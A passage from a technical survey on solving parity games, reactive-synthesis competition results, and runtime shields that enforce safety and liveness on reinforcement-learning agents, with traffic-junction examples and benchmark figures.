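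The environment can't both return to D and avoid C, though it can do either alone. In the proof, van der Heijden reasons that if the player must pass a dangerous position to get back to a candidate, step 3 would have removed the candidate. But the player may never go back. Testing the system first wouldn't help either, because D would then be the dangerous position. The environment can force the play there from everywhere, so step 3 would remove every candidate. The proof that the algorithm always finds the smallest dominion therefore fails on the same game.

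### OpenAI's quasi-polynomial algorithms

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection on complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, lists several of them under the title "Quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games".

For parity games, this would be another quasi-polynomial algorithm, a class known since 2017. The larger claim is about mean-payoff and stochastic games. In a mean-payoff game, every edge has a number, and the system wants the long-run average to be at least zero. A stochastic game also has positions where chance picks the next edge. Fijalkow, Gawrychowski and Ohlmann had shown that the universal-graph method can't give a quasi-polynomial algorithm for mean-payoff games with large numbers, so a correct algorithm would need a new idea.

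The repository's description warns that the manuscripts are at different stages of verification. Some are formalized in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, but "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*). *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that three manuscripts without Lean proofs were later withdrawn.

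A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen analyzed OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations and found that the Lean code doesn't match the argument in the paper, although Hansen thinks the code contains a solution. For a game solver, an engineer would need to check that the formal theorem covers both correctness and running time, and that the program implements the algorithm in the theorem.

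### Linear programming and the size of the numbers

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a further claim that could affect parity games. A linear program is the problem of maximizing a linear expression whose variables must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the known polynomial-time algorithms for this problem are only weakly polynomial, because they may perform more arithmetic operations when the numbers in the program are longer. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on the number of variables and inequalities.

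OpenAI claims such an algorithm in a 58-page manuscript. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that the company says key claims are formalized in Lean. No human had publicly checked the proof by then, and as of 29 November nobody had withdrawn the claim.

Schewe reduced parity games to linear programming in 2009. The following program, based on the same connection, shows why OpenAI's result wouldn't automatically put parity games in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time:

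1. Give each even priority *p* the weight *n*^*p* and each odd priority the weight −*n*^*p*. On a loop of at most *n* positions, the highest priority outweighs all the others together, so the total is positive if the loop favours the system and negative otherwise.
2. Give each position *v* a variable *X*ᵥ between 0 and 1, and choose a number *B* greater than *n*^*n*. Let *w* be the weight of the priority at *v*. If the environment moves at *v*, require *X*ᵥ ≤ *B*^*w* · *X*ᵤ for every edge from *v* to a position *u*. If the system moves there, require only that *X*ᵥ is at most the sum of these terms over all its edges.
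3. Maximize the sum of all the variables. The system wins exactly from those positions where *X*ᵥ is greater than 0.

The sum in step 2 represents the system's choice of its best edge. It is at most *n* times its largest term, so adding the terms instead of taking the largest introduces an error of at most a factor of *n* per move. Around a loop, these errors multiply to at most *n*^*n*. This is less than *B*, so they can't compensate for a negative total weight, and every variable on a losing loop must be 0.

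The program has only one variable per position and at most one inequality per edge, apart from the bounds 0 and 1. But for the junction with 2.4 million positions and a highest priority of 8, its largest coefficient has about 5.6 × 10^58 bits. A strongly polynomial algorithm would need a reasonable number of additions and multiplications, but no computer could store the numbers involved. For any fixed number of priorities, the coefficients have polynomial length, but the exponent of that polynomial grows with *d*, as in the classical algorithms.

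Writing each coefficient as a short recipe, such as repeated squaring, shifts the difficulty to comparing numbers, which the algorithm must do to decide its next step. When Schewe published his reduction, nobody knew a polynomial-time method for comparing two numbers given only by such recipes.

Another possible connection uses the simplex method, which solves a linear program by moving along the edges of a many-sided shape from corner to corner. In 2014 Allamigeon, Benchimol and colleagues showed that a strongly polynomial simplex algorithm would solve mean-payoff games, and therefore parity games, in polynomial time if it chose its moves from combinatorial information alone. This route now looks closed, because OpenAI claimed in its November release that some shapes have corners so far apart that no path along the edges between them has polynomial length. Huiberts hadn't read the proof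 but believed the claim because it has a Lean certificate.

*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists a different result that would settle the question directly, a polynomial-time algorithm for finding optimal strategies in two-player stochastic games with perfect information. In these games, both players know the current position and all earlier moves. Known reductions turn a parity game into a mean-payoff game with the weights from step 1, and then into a stochastic game of this kind. These reductions use *n*^*p* itself rather than *B* raised to that power. The largest weight in the junction has about 170 bits, which is no obstacle.

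If the algorithm is correct and its running time is polynomial in the length of its input, parity games are in P. Kalai published the list on 28 November. By then, experts had exchanged emails about the new results, and Jesús De Loera was planning an online seminar to study them. An announcement at that stage justifies examining the proof but not yet treating the problem as solved.

### What a polynomial algorithm would change for a shield

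The largest theoretical gain would be for objectives with many priorities relative to the size of the game. Büchi games, GR(1) games and most other games from LTL synthesis already have polynomial bounds. A new algorithm would help for these games only if it had a smaller exponent or ran faster on typical games.

Even if van der Heijden's algorithm were correct, its claimed bound of O(*n*² · (*n* + *m*)) would allow about 1.4 × 10^20 steps for the four-road junction with failing detectors. But Zielonka's algorithm solves both versions of that game with at most five passes over the edges, or about 110 million edge visits.

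No solver can make the game smaller, because the automaton and the model determine its size. With eight roads and failing detectors, the game can have about 9 × 10^15 edges. At a billion edges per second, a program would need more than three months to process each edge once.

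## 2014 to 2026: what the synthesis competition measured

The reactive synthesis competition (SYNTCOMP) has tested synthesis tools on a shared set of specifications every year since 2014. Its results give evidence about which step takes longest in a real tool, which worst-case bounds don't show. They suggest that for LTL formulas, building the automaton usually takes longer than solving the game. Most of these formulas come without a separate model of the environment, so the relative times may be different for a shield.

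### Tracks, rules and benchmarks

The first two competitions covered only safety specifications, written as circuits that detect violations. The organizers added a track for LTL formulas in 2016 and one for ready-made parity games in 2020. The archive *Data, scripts, and results from SYNTCOMP 2024* (2024) also covers a track for LTLf, a version of LTL for finite runs.

The competition has two tasks. In realizability checking, a tool only has to decide whether any controller satisfies the specification. In synthesis, it also has to produce a controller as a circuit, which the organizers test with a model checker. A circuit as small as the best known one earns two points, and one ten times larger earns one point.

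A tool can decide a formula and still fail the synthesis task. *The 4th Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2017)* (Jacobs, Basset and colleagues, 2017) reports that tools had an hour per formula. The tool ltlsynt decided 195 formulas but got credit for only 182 in the synthesis task, because the model checker couldn't verify the other 13 circuits within another hour.

Many formulas belong to parameterized families. These include several kinds of arbiter for a variable number of clients, a load balancer for a variable number of servers, and a "collector", which signals when all its clients have sent a certain signal. The AMBA bus controller appears both whole and as eight components that a tool can synthesize separately. Other formulas describe an escalator, a music app and the controllers of simulated cars.

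Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2025) note in *SemML* that raising a benchmark family's parameter by one often more than doubles the number of states. Most instances of a family are therefore either trivial or infeasible, and a tool that is twice as fast may solve just one more. In 2017 only the tool Party decided the simple arbiter with parameter 12 and the prioritized arbiter with parameter 7. In tests published in 2025, the tool Strix solved one version of the collector up to instance 14, while SemML also solved instance 15.

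### How many formulas the tools solve

The table gives the number of formulas each tool decided in the realizability task. The last column covers tools that use bounded synthesis or the related counter games, which avoid determinization.

| Year | Formulas | Strix | ltlsynt | Best tool without determinization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 244 | – | 195 | 224 (Party) |
| 2018 | 286 | 267 | 239 | 244 (BoSy) |
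| 2019 | 434 | 418 | 361 | – |
| 2020 | 434 | 424 | 398 | – |
| 2021 | 924 | 827 | 745 | 730 (sdf) |

The figures from 2018 onwards come from *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* by Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues (2022). Elsewhere they count 346 formulas for 2019 and 2020, fewer than Strix solved, and 942 for 2021. The percentages aren't comparable between years in any case, because the organizers add larger instances when a family becomes too easy.

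Strix kept winning the LTL tracks until its developers stopped entering it in 2023. SemML won the realizability task in 2024, and ltlsynt won the LTL tracks in 2025. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop say in *SemML 2.0* (2026) that ltlsynt hadn't changed since 2024, but that new formulas had triggered an easily fixed crash in SemML.

They also tested four tools on all 1,585 formulas of the 2025 competition, with a limit of 30 minutes per formula:

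| Tool | Decided | Produced a state machine | Produced a circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,391 | 1,375 |
| SemML 1.0 | 1,361 | – | 1,273 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,314 | 1,330 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,204 | 1,213 |

The SemML developers ran these tests themselves, and the results are not official. All four tools solved 924 of the formulas in under ten seconds, and none solved 128, so the differences come from the remaining 533. On formulas that took at least one tool more than 30 seconds, SemML 2.0 produced circuits about 2.6 times as fast as Strix and 3.9 times as fast as ltlsynt.

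Writing out the controller can be a serious obstacle even when a tool can decide the winner. For 106 formulas, ltlsynt could decide the winner but not produce a circuit in time. This is slightly more than the 93 formulas by which it trailed SemML 2.0 in the realizability task.

### Which step takes longest

Maximilien Colange and Thibaud Michaud entered ltlsynt in the 2017 competition. It decided more formulas than the best tools of the previous year, even though it used deterministic automata and parity games, an approach most researchers then thought impractical. In preliminary experiments on the 2016 formulas, Colange and Michaud found that the bottleneck was determinization, not solving the parity game.

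They had implemented two game solvers, Zielonka's recursive algorithm and the then-new quasi-polynomial algorithm of Calude and colleagues. Zielonka's was faster on these formulas, so they made it the default. Solving the game was also the part of the problem that took less computation.

Jacobs and colleagues report the finding without giving a time for each step. It also applies to an early version of ltlsynt, which has since changed how it translates formulas. But they make a similar claim in their report on 2018 to 2021, where they call generating the full parity automaton "clearly the bottleneck" for tools of this type, again without timings. Křetínský and colleagues likewise wrote in 2025 that automaton construction is usually the biggest bottleneck in LTL synthesis.

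The parity-game track comes closer to measuring the steps separately, because its tools receive a finished automaton. For 2020, the organizers tried to translate the competition's LTL formulas with the Spot library and obtained about 120 automata. All three solvers solved every resulting game, with reported solving times of 1.6, 6.8 and 12.7 seconds. Participants noted that most of the work was reading the input and building the game in memory.

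This confirms that the games are easy when the automaton is small. It doesn't show that they stay easy when the automaton is large, because many formulas were never translated into an automaton, and the automata that were built were small. In 2021 the organizers added 217 artificial games, some of them harder. Strix's solver solved 150 of these, and Knor, which stores the game in binary decision diagrams, solved 216.

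In 2021, tools based on parity automata solved 842 of the 942 formulas, and tools that avoid determinization solved 761. Together they solved 869, of which 108 were solved only by the first type and 27 only by the second. The median formula length was 896 characters overall but 3,282 for those that no parity-based tool solved. These results give some indirect evidence that large automata are the main obstacle, although long formulas can be hard for other reasons too.

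Tools that avoid determinization depend instead on the bound *B* on visits to bad states. One such tool is Acacia bonsai, whose developers measured the bound needed for 667 formulas that it solved within about a minute. *B* = 2 was enough for 546 of them, and none needed more than 8. The eight-road junction where drivers may turn round needs *B* = 15. Formulas that need a large bound are less likely to be solved in a minute, so small bounds are probably less common than this sample suggests.

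### Building only part of the automaton

*The 5th Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2018)* (Jacobs, Bloem and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways Strix reduces the work. First, it splits the formula into smaller parts and translates each one. Most parts are simple conditions such as safety, and only a few need a more complicated automaton. Second, it starts solving the game before the automaton is complete, and builds more of it only if that matters for the result.

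To solve a partly explored game, the tool counts every unexplored position as lost for the system. If the system still wins, the formula is realizable, whatever the unexplored part looks like. The tool also runs the opposite test, counting unexplored positions as lost for the environment.

At the eight-road junction with failing detectors, for example, a controller that always serves the road at the back of the ordered list goes through only 8 different lists. A tool therefore needs only 8 of the automaton's 40,320 states if it happens to explore this strategy first.

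In the harder version, where a green light requires a detector that has just worked, the environment can lead a controller that serves every available road through all 40,320 lists by letting one detector work at a time. According to Křetínský and colleagues, many of the competition's realizable formulas are arbiters with the same problem. A tool has to explore nearly the whole state space, so any time it spends choosing a clever order is wasted.

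Where the order does matter, Strix scores each state by the fraction of truth assignments that satisfy its formula and puts all unexplored states in a single queue ordered by this score. SemML's developers argue that the score ignores the timing of events, and that with a single queue Strix may keep exploring states with extreme scores while a successor that would settle the game remains unexplored.

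SemML makes its choices locally instead:

1. At each of the system's positions, it explores the most promising move. At each of the environment's positions, it has to explore every move.
2. When no position lacks a required successor, it tries to solve the game explored so far.
3. If neither player wins yet, it returns to positions where it may have chosen badly, explores the next best move there, and continues from step 1.

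SemML alternates between searching for a winning strategy for the system and searching for one for the environment. A machine-learning model ranks the moves. A bad ranking can waste a lot of time but can't make the answer wrong, because the game solver still has to find a winning strategy. The model has to give hundreds of recommendations per second, so each version consists of 15 small decision trees. Larger models ranked moves more accurately, but they were so slow that SemML solved fewer formulas with them.

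Learning contributed little to the competition results of SemML's first version. On the 2024 formulas, Strix solved 978, SemML without the learned model 999, and the complete SemML 1,000, so nearly all of the improvement came from the new search and better engineering. One change merges positions from which the system has the same moves with the same priorities. On instance 14 of the collector benchmark, this reduced the game from over 19 million states in Strix to 60,000 in SemML.

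The learned model helped more on 200 artificial formulas similar to its training data. Strix solved 30 of them, SemML without learning solved 67, and the complete SemML solved 83. SemML 2.0 has a revised model and solves 51 more of the 2025 formulas than version 1.0 in the realizability task, but its developers also changed other parts. They say a better variable order in the decision diagrams was a key factor in solving an entire family of circuits.

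ltlsynt still builds the whole automaton. It tries to keep the automaton small by splitting the specification into independent problems where possible and by simplifying the result, and it checks whether there is an obvious strategy before doing any of the expensive work.

### How far the results apply to shields

A typical formula in the LTL track has few variables. The median in 2021 was four inputs and three outputs, while a position in the eight-road junction's model takes 37 bits to encode. The formula is the tool's only description of the environment, so the game is played on the automaton alone. A shield's game is played on the product of the automaton and a model of the environment, and the model may be far larger than the automaton.

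This can change which step takes longer. Suppose building one automaton state takes as long as processing a million positions of the game. For four roads, translating the junction's original formula gives 64 automaton states, and building them takes as long as processing 64 million positions. The game has only 400,000 positions, so building the automaton takes longer. For eight roads, the 2,048 automaton states correspond to about 2 billion positions, but the game has 14.4 billion, so solving the game takes longer.

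The competition provides little direct evidence about large models. In 2018 it received a set of formulas based on models of physical systems, including four versions of an inverted pendulum. These are closer to shield synthesis problems because each formula describes a finite model made by dividing a continuous system into pieces. Some were so long that converting them to another file format took more than 20 minutes, so the organizers left out the whole set. Brorholt and colleagues' method avoids this conversion by working directly on the grid. A tool for shields should likewise accept the model as a separate input.

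The safety track is a better match in this respect. Its circuits can describe very large state spaces compactly, and in one family the task is to make a robot evade a moving obstacle. There is no formula to translate, so the only difficulty is solving the game and, in the synthesis task, writing out the controller. In 2017 the best tool decided 186 of 234 specifications, using four processor cores for up to an hour on each. The organizers choose specifications of varied difficulty, so this isn't a typical success rate, but it shows that a tool can fail on a large model even without liveness or determinization.

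Exploring only part of the game is also less useful for a shield than for a synthesis tool, which can stop at the first winning strategy. At the junction with failing detectors, the tool can stop after 8 lists, but a shield built from those 8 would force the agent to serve the roads in one fixed order. Allowing any other order requires checking which of the other lists are also winning. A shield could start with a small explored region and expand it later, but it would block many harmless actions in the meantime.

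A shield can skip some of the work that synthesis requires. The game solver in SemML 2.0 often finds several correct moves for a position, and the system may use any of them. The tool then spends a lot of effort selecting moves that give a small controller. A shield would instead keep the whole set and let the agent choose.

However, there may be no single best set of moves to keep. In an example from Křetínský and colleagues, two positions each have one edge to the goal and one edge to the other position. Moving to the other position is harmless if the system then goes to the goal, but if both positions allow this move, the system can go back and forth forever. A solver therefore has to forbid one of the two moves between the positions, and the choice is arbitrary because they are equally good.

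## 2015 to 2026: shields that preserve liveness, and what they cost

The first shields, introduced in *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015), corrected finished systems rather than learning agents. The shield sits between a reactive system, such as a circuit, and its outputs. It needs the safety specification but no model of the environment or knowledge of the system's internals. When an output would violate the specification, the shield replaces it and must return control within *k* steps unless another error follows.

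Suppose a faulty controller at the junction switches straight from green on road 1 to green on road 2. The shield shows red for one step. If the controller keeps road 2 on green, the shield outputs that green at the next step, so *k* = 1 is enough.

After an error, the shield can't determine which correct output the system should have produced, so the construction tracks every state that the specification automaton could have reached with a correct output. This is the subset construction again, with up to 2^*q* sets for *q* states. The automaton for the lights only has to store the current phase, so there are at most 2⁵ = 32 sets for four roads and 2⁹ = 512 for eight.

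### How a correct repair can starve a road

A shield of this kind can destroy liveness. For example, a controller might give roads 1, 2, 3 and 4 one step of green each, in turn, and never show red. It breaks the safety rule at every step, but it serves every road. The shield allows the green for road 1 and replaces the green for road 2 with red. The green for road 3 now follows a red phase, so the shield allows it, but it replaces the green for road 4 with red. This repeats in every cycle, so roads 2 and 4 never get a green.

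To serve all four roads, the shield must sometimes hold red for an extra step, after which roads 2 and 4 legally get green lights. A shield for safety alone would never do this, because it means replacing an output that violates nothing.

The journal version of *Shield Synthesis* (Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017) added shields that correct errors while preserving liveness properties. If the system's own outputs satisfy such a property, the corrected outputs must satisfy it too. For the junction, the condition could be "if the controller gives every road a green infinitely often, so does the shield". This is a GR(1)-style joint implication, with three priorities and *k*² automaton states for *k* roads. Multiplying phases, sets and automaton states gives at most 5 × 32 × 16 = 2,560 combinations for four roads and 9 × 512 × 64 = 294,912 for eight, not counting some bookkeeping. A shield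 that preserves each road's service separately would need the much larger ordered lists.

These games are small because they leave out the traffic, which works when the specification only concerns the outputs. A learning agent's shield usually has to depend on what an action will lead to, so the game must include a model of the environment. With the traffic model included, the game for eight roads has 1.8 billion positions.

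### Why no shield permits every acceptable delay

A safety objective has a most permissive shield, which allows every move that stays in the winning region, but a liveness objective generally has none.

At the junction, let shield n allow the controller at most n unnecessary red steps before it serves a waiting road, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every such shield is correct, and each permits more than the one before. A most permissive shield would have to permit everything that any of them permits. After any number n of unnecessary red steps, it would have to allow another, because shield n + 1 does, so it would allow red forever.

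This problem doesn't arise for some liveness objectives, because the structure of the graph guarantees progress. In general, though, an engineer has to choose how much delay to tolerate.

### A counter for each road

The simplest choice is to put a fixed limit *B* on every wait and enforce it with one counter per road, as in the counter game for synthesis without determinization. This turns the objective into a safety objective, which has a most permissive shield.

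For a shield, however, the game also includes the traffic model, and *k* counters multiply the model's positions by up to (*B* + 1)^*k*:

| Longest wait allowed | Positions, 4 roads | Positions, 8 roads |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (Büchi game) | 400,000 | 14.4 billion |
| 7 steps | 410 million | impossible to meet |
| 15 steps | 6.6 billion | 7.7 × 10^18 |
| 60 steps | 1.4 trillion | 3.5 × 10^23 |

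At the junction, a program can sort the counters instead of listing all these positions, because the limits 7, 5, 3 and 1 from the counter game become *B*, *B* − 2, *B* − 4 and so on for any *B*. But somebody has to find such a rule first, and a maze or a warehouse is unlikely to have one this short.

### Strategy templates

In the example from Křetínský and colleagues, where two positions each have an edge to the goal and an edge to the other position, a solver has to forbid one harmless edge. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, avoid this with conditions on how often the play uses an edge. A strategy template has three kinds of condition:

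- The play never takes an **unsafe** edge.
- The play takes a **co-live** edge only finitely often.
- A **live group** is a set of edges. If the play visits the positions where these edges start infinitely often, it also takes edges from the group infinitely often.

In the example, the two edges to the goal form one live group. The play may go back and forth between the two positions any number of times, but not forever. Putting the edges in two separate groups would be stricter than necessary, because a winning strategy that always moves from the first position to the second and then to the goal would violate the first position's group.

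Co-live edges are for objectives like "the drone eventually stays in its zone for good". The edges that leave the zone are co-live, so the drone may take them only finitely many times.

The junction needs no co-live edges. The unsafe edges go directly from one green to another, and each road *i* has two live groups:

1. the switches from red to green on road *i* while cars are waiting there;
2. the switches from another road's green to red while cars are waiting on road *i*.

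Suppose road *i* has waiting cars and never gets a green again. If the lights are red infinitely often, the first group requires a green for road *i*, a contradiction. Otherwise, the lights eventually stay on another road's green forever, and the second group requires a switch to red, also a contradiction. Conversely, a controller that serves every waiting road has to make these switches, because queues persist and every new green follows a red phase. The template therefore describes exactly the runs that satisfy the specification. It has 8 live groups for four roads and 16 for eight, and it doesn't prescribe an order for the roads.

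Anand and colleagues state that computing a template has the same worst-case complexity as computing a single strategy. For a Büchi objective, this is because the solver only has to record edges that it already examines. The attractor computation adds positions in rounds, and for each round it finds the edges that lead to an earlier round. These edges form a live group, which a play would violate if it kept returning to that round without ever reaching an earlier one. The opponent's positions need no condition, since all their edges lead to earlier rounds.

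A shield built from a template also needs some way to decide when a delay has lasted long enough. No finite delay violates a live group, so the template alone doesn't determine a particular moment at which the shield must act.

### The STARs shield

In STARs, short for Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields, the decision comes from counters and probabilities. Anand and colleagues start from a trained agent that assigns a probability to each action. The offline part has three steps:

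1. Extract a game graph from the MDP. To guarantee the objective on every run, use a two-player game. To guarantee it with probability one, keep chance as a random player instead.
2. Combine the graph with the specification to get a parity game.
3. Compute a winning strategy template.

Computing the template requires only the graph, not the exact probabilities, the rewards or the agent's policy. An engineer can therefore retrain the agent without recomputing the template.

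At runtime, the shield adjusts the agent's probabilities before drawing an action. The engineer sets two numbers, an enforcement parameter *γ* and a small threshold *θ*. At each step, the shield does the following:

1. Set the probability of every unsafe action to zero.
2. From each co-live action, subtract *γ* times the number of times the agent has taken it so far.
3. To each action in a live group, add *γ* times the number of visits to the group's starting positions since the agent last took an action from the group.
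4. Replace negative values with zero and rescale the rest so that they add up to one.
5. Set every probability that is at most *θ* to zero, rescale again and draw the action.

The shield removes a co-live action after at most about 1/*γ* uses. An action in a live group becomes more likely with every missed opportunity, until the probabilities of the alternatives fall to the threshold and the shield removes them. The count of missed opportunities then returns to zero.

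The ε-greedy agent at the four-road junction chooses red with probability 96% and each of the four greens with probability 1%. Suppose the lights are red, cars are waiting only on road 3, and *θ* is 0.05. The rule then gives these waiting times:

| *γ* | Average number of decisions until road 3 gets a green | Latest possible decision |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | about 100 | no limit |
| 0.01 | 14 | 1,821st |
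| 0.1 | 5.2 | 183rd |
| 1 | 2.7 | 20th |

The guaranteed limit is much longer than the typical wait. For *γ* = 0.1, road 3 has a less than 0.1% chance of waiting more than 15 decisions.

At the first decision, all four greens have a probability of 1%, which is below the threshold *θ*, so the shield blocks the actions that the specification requires. Lowering *θ* to 0.001 allows them, but for *γ* = 0.1 it delays the guaranteed green from the 183rd to the 9,591st decision in a red phase. The threshold must also stay below one divided by the number of actions, or the shield might remove all of them. If an agent always chooses one fixed action, every other action needs a small added probability, because the shield could otherwise have nothing left to rescale.

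### What the shield guarantees

Anand and colleagues prove that every run from the winning region satisfies the objective, either surely or with probability one, depending on the game. The proof assumes a fixed *γ*, but users may change it while the agent is running, for example by raising it when a robot's battery is low. The guarantee still holds as long as *γ* stays above some fixed positive value. If *γ* kept falling towards zero, the bonus for an overdue action might never become large enough.

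Minimal interference is harder to define for liveness than for safety, where there either is or isn't a reason to block an action. Anand and colleagues consider all histories of a given length that can be extended to a run satisfying the objective. For any *ε*, they can choose *γ* and *θ* so that the shield lowers the probability of each such history by less than *ε*. If the template has only live groups, they can also make the average change to the agent's action probabilities as small as desired.

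If every state is winning, the shielded agent's discounted reward can come arbitrarily close to the original. For the same to hold for the average reward over an infinite run, the whole MDP must also be an end component in which the highest priority is even. The agent can then collect reward for long stretches and make short trips to satisfy the objective.

In such an end component, an agent that gives every action a positive probability satisfies the objective almost surely without any shield, just as the ε-greedy agent does at the junction. The shield adds control over how often the agent visits states with even priorities. Anand and colleagues prove that, in the two-player version, the agent can achieve any chosen frequency up to 1/*s*, where *s* is the number of states. In the random version, the frequency also depends on the probabilities. The general guarantee is weak. For the four-road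 junction, with its 400,000 game positions, it would guarantee at most one visit every 400,000 steps, so the practical case for the shield depends on experiments.

### Robots, cooks and a lunar lander

In the first benchmark, FactoryBot, a robot moves on a square grid with 5 to 13 cells per side. Anand and colleagues trained the robot to maximize its average reward and then required it to visit a target region infinitely often. They generated 194 grids with the target close to the reward and 189 with the target far from it, and ran the robot on each grid for 100,000 steps. Raising *γ* made the robot visit the target more often and collect less reward, and the trade-off was steeper when the target was far away.

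At a similar reward, the shielded robot visited the target much more often than a robot whose agent was simply made more random. Extra randomness couldn't raise the frequency of visits above a very low level, because it sends the robot everywhere and not just to the target. The shield wasn't compared with the closest earlier liveness shield, published by Avni and colleagues in 2019, because the code for that shield isn't public.

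The second benchmark, Overcooked-AI, tests how much computation synthesis takes. Two agents cook soups in a shared kitchen, and the specification is a Büchi objective that requires soups with certain ingredients to be served again and again. Anand and colleagues listed all states of the kitchen explicitly, which gave graphs with 68,000 to 2.2 million states. Their Python prototype took about an hour on graphs with millions of states, running on a 32-core machine with up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

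In the third benchmark, a simulated spacecraft has to land between two flags. Its true state has eight continuous dimensions. The game keeps only the horizontal and vertical position, on a 60 × 60 grid, and assumes that every action moves the lander by exactly one cell. This is a much bolder simplification than the grids for safety shields, which include every cell the system might reach. It proves nothing about the real lander, but it does produce a shield that is useful in practice. Over 200 starting conditions, the results were:

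| Shield | Landed on the pad | Average steps for a landing on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety only | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

The original agent had learned only to land safely somewhere. The safety shield kept the lander inside the environment and stopped it from landing off the pad, but did not steer it towards the pad. The 87% figure is for a well-chosen *γ*.

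### Adding an objective to a running shield

If a new objective is added while the agent is running, a conventional synthesis tool has to solve a game for the old and new objectives together. A tool that uses strategy templates can compute a template for the new objective alone and merge it with the existing one. The merged template contains the unsafe edges, co-live edges and live groups of both.

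At the junction, this makes the cyclic automaton unnecessary. Each road has its own Büchi objective on the model of 100,000 positions, and the tool can add roads to the specification one at a time. Solving the games for all four roads takes about as much work as solving one game with 400,000 positions, but no single game is larger than the model.

Two templates can conflict, for example when one forbids the only edge in the other's live group. This could happen with the drone that can patrol either gate forever but not both. The tool then has to resolve the conflict, which may take more computation. The guarantee also holds only if the agent can still satisfy all objectives together from its position when the update takes effect. Anand and colleagues argue that this is common in robotics, since most robots can retrace their path and reach every relevant place again from any safe position.

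If a broken actuator makes an action permanently unavailable, the tool similarly marks the action as unsafe and resolves any conflicts. If the action fails only occasionally, the shield excludes it while the fault lasts. Anand and colleagues describe, in the earlier version of their work, an interface that lets users draw walls or add target cells while the robot moves, and the program recomputes the shield. They don't say how long these updates take.

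### Repairing a specification when the environment misbehaves

Georgescu and colleagues consider a different kind of change, where the environment breaks an assumption the shield relies on. They start from a GR(1) specification and use its winning region as the shield. This shield blocks every action that would put the objective out of reach, so progress always remains possible. It doesn't force the agent to make progress, though, so the all-red controller would pass. The paper's title includes "liveness-preserving", but Georgescu and colleagues say explicitly that the shield doesn't enforce liveness.

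Their main contribution is what happens after an assumption fails:

1. A checker compares every step with the assumptions and pauses the agent when one is violated.
2. A program called ILASP, which learns logical rules from examples, proposes weaker assumptions that allow the observed behaviour.
3. Spectra, a GR(1) synthesis tool, tests whether the system can still meet its guarantees. If it can, Spectra computes the new winning region.
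4. Otherwise Spectra returns a counterstrategy, which is a way for the environment to force a violation. ILASP uses it to weaken the guarantees, and the test starts again.

In the Minepump example, a pump has to run after high water and stay off after methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The specification has three Boolean variables and assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two guarantees can't both hold at the next step. The repair drops the assumption and requires pumping only after high water without methane. Pumping despite the methane would be equally consistent logically, so the choice relies on the judgement that an explosion is worse than a flood.

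Georgescu and colleagues trained an agent in a mine where the two hazards never coincide and then tested it in one where they can:

| Controller | Reward in the test | Episodes that satisfied the repaired guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Agent with the original shield | −747 | 0% |
| Agent with the repaired shield | −765 | 100% |
| Fixed controller synthesized from the repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |

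The original shield failed because it had no permitted action when both hazards occurred, so it let the agent take any action. The last two rows show the benefit of computing a whole winning region. The agent used its freedom to pump when electricity was cheap, while the fixed controller pumped only when necessary.

The second test uses the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The agent sees the screen, but the specification covers only oxygen, depth, four possible diver depths and a few flags. It leaves out the enemies and all horizontal movement. The specification uses 25 Boolean variables, which have about 34 million assignments.

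In the test, the oxygen starts to fall twice as fast when it reaches 48 of 64 units. The submarine moves four units of depth per step, so a trip to the deepest divers at 92 and back takes 46 steps and, at the normal rate, 46 units of oxygen. With the faster rate, the first 16 steps use 16 units and the other 30 would use 60, which is more than the remaining 48, so the repair has to give up these divers. The submarine can still reach the divers at depth 68, because that trip takes 34 steps and uses 52 of the 64 units.

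The submarine ran out of oxygen in every test episode with the original shield and in none with the repaired one. However, the agent's average reward fell from 225 in training to 59, and Georgescu and colleagues suggest that the agent might need retraining.

All these success rates measure safety. In Seaquest, they measure whether the submarine avoided running out of oxygen, but not whether it kept rescuing divers. For Minepump, Georgescu and colleagues also specify a liveness guarantee, that high water always recedes eventually. The controller can meet it only under the assumption that methane is absent for two consecutive steps infinitely often, since the pump could otherwise never run. No finite observation can refute this assumption, so the checker can't start a repair and can only warn an engineer when the methane has lasted suspiciously long.

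### What has been measured

The two groups report little about computing time. In the table, a dash means that they give no figure.

| System | Size of the model | Automaton states | Priorities | First synthesis | Synthesis after a change | Time per step at runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactoryBot (Anand and colleagues) | 25 to 169 cells | – | 2 | – | – | – |
| Overcooked-AI (Anand and colleagues) | 68,000 to 2.2 million states | – | 2 | about 1 hour | – | – |
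| Lunar lander (Anand and colleagues) | 3,600 cells | – | – | – | – | – |
| Minepump (Georgescu and colleagues) | 3 Boolean variables | – | safety only | – | – | – |
| Seaquest (Georgescu and colleagues) | 25 Boolean variables | 20 | 3 | – | – | – |

The size of the Seaquest automaton follows from the specification, which has five recurring assumptions and four recurring guarantees. Judging by the figures, none of these objectives needs more than three priorities, so the experiments hardly test the differences between parity game algorithms.

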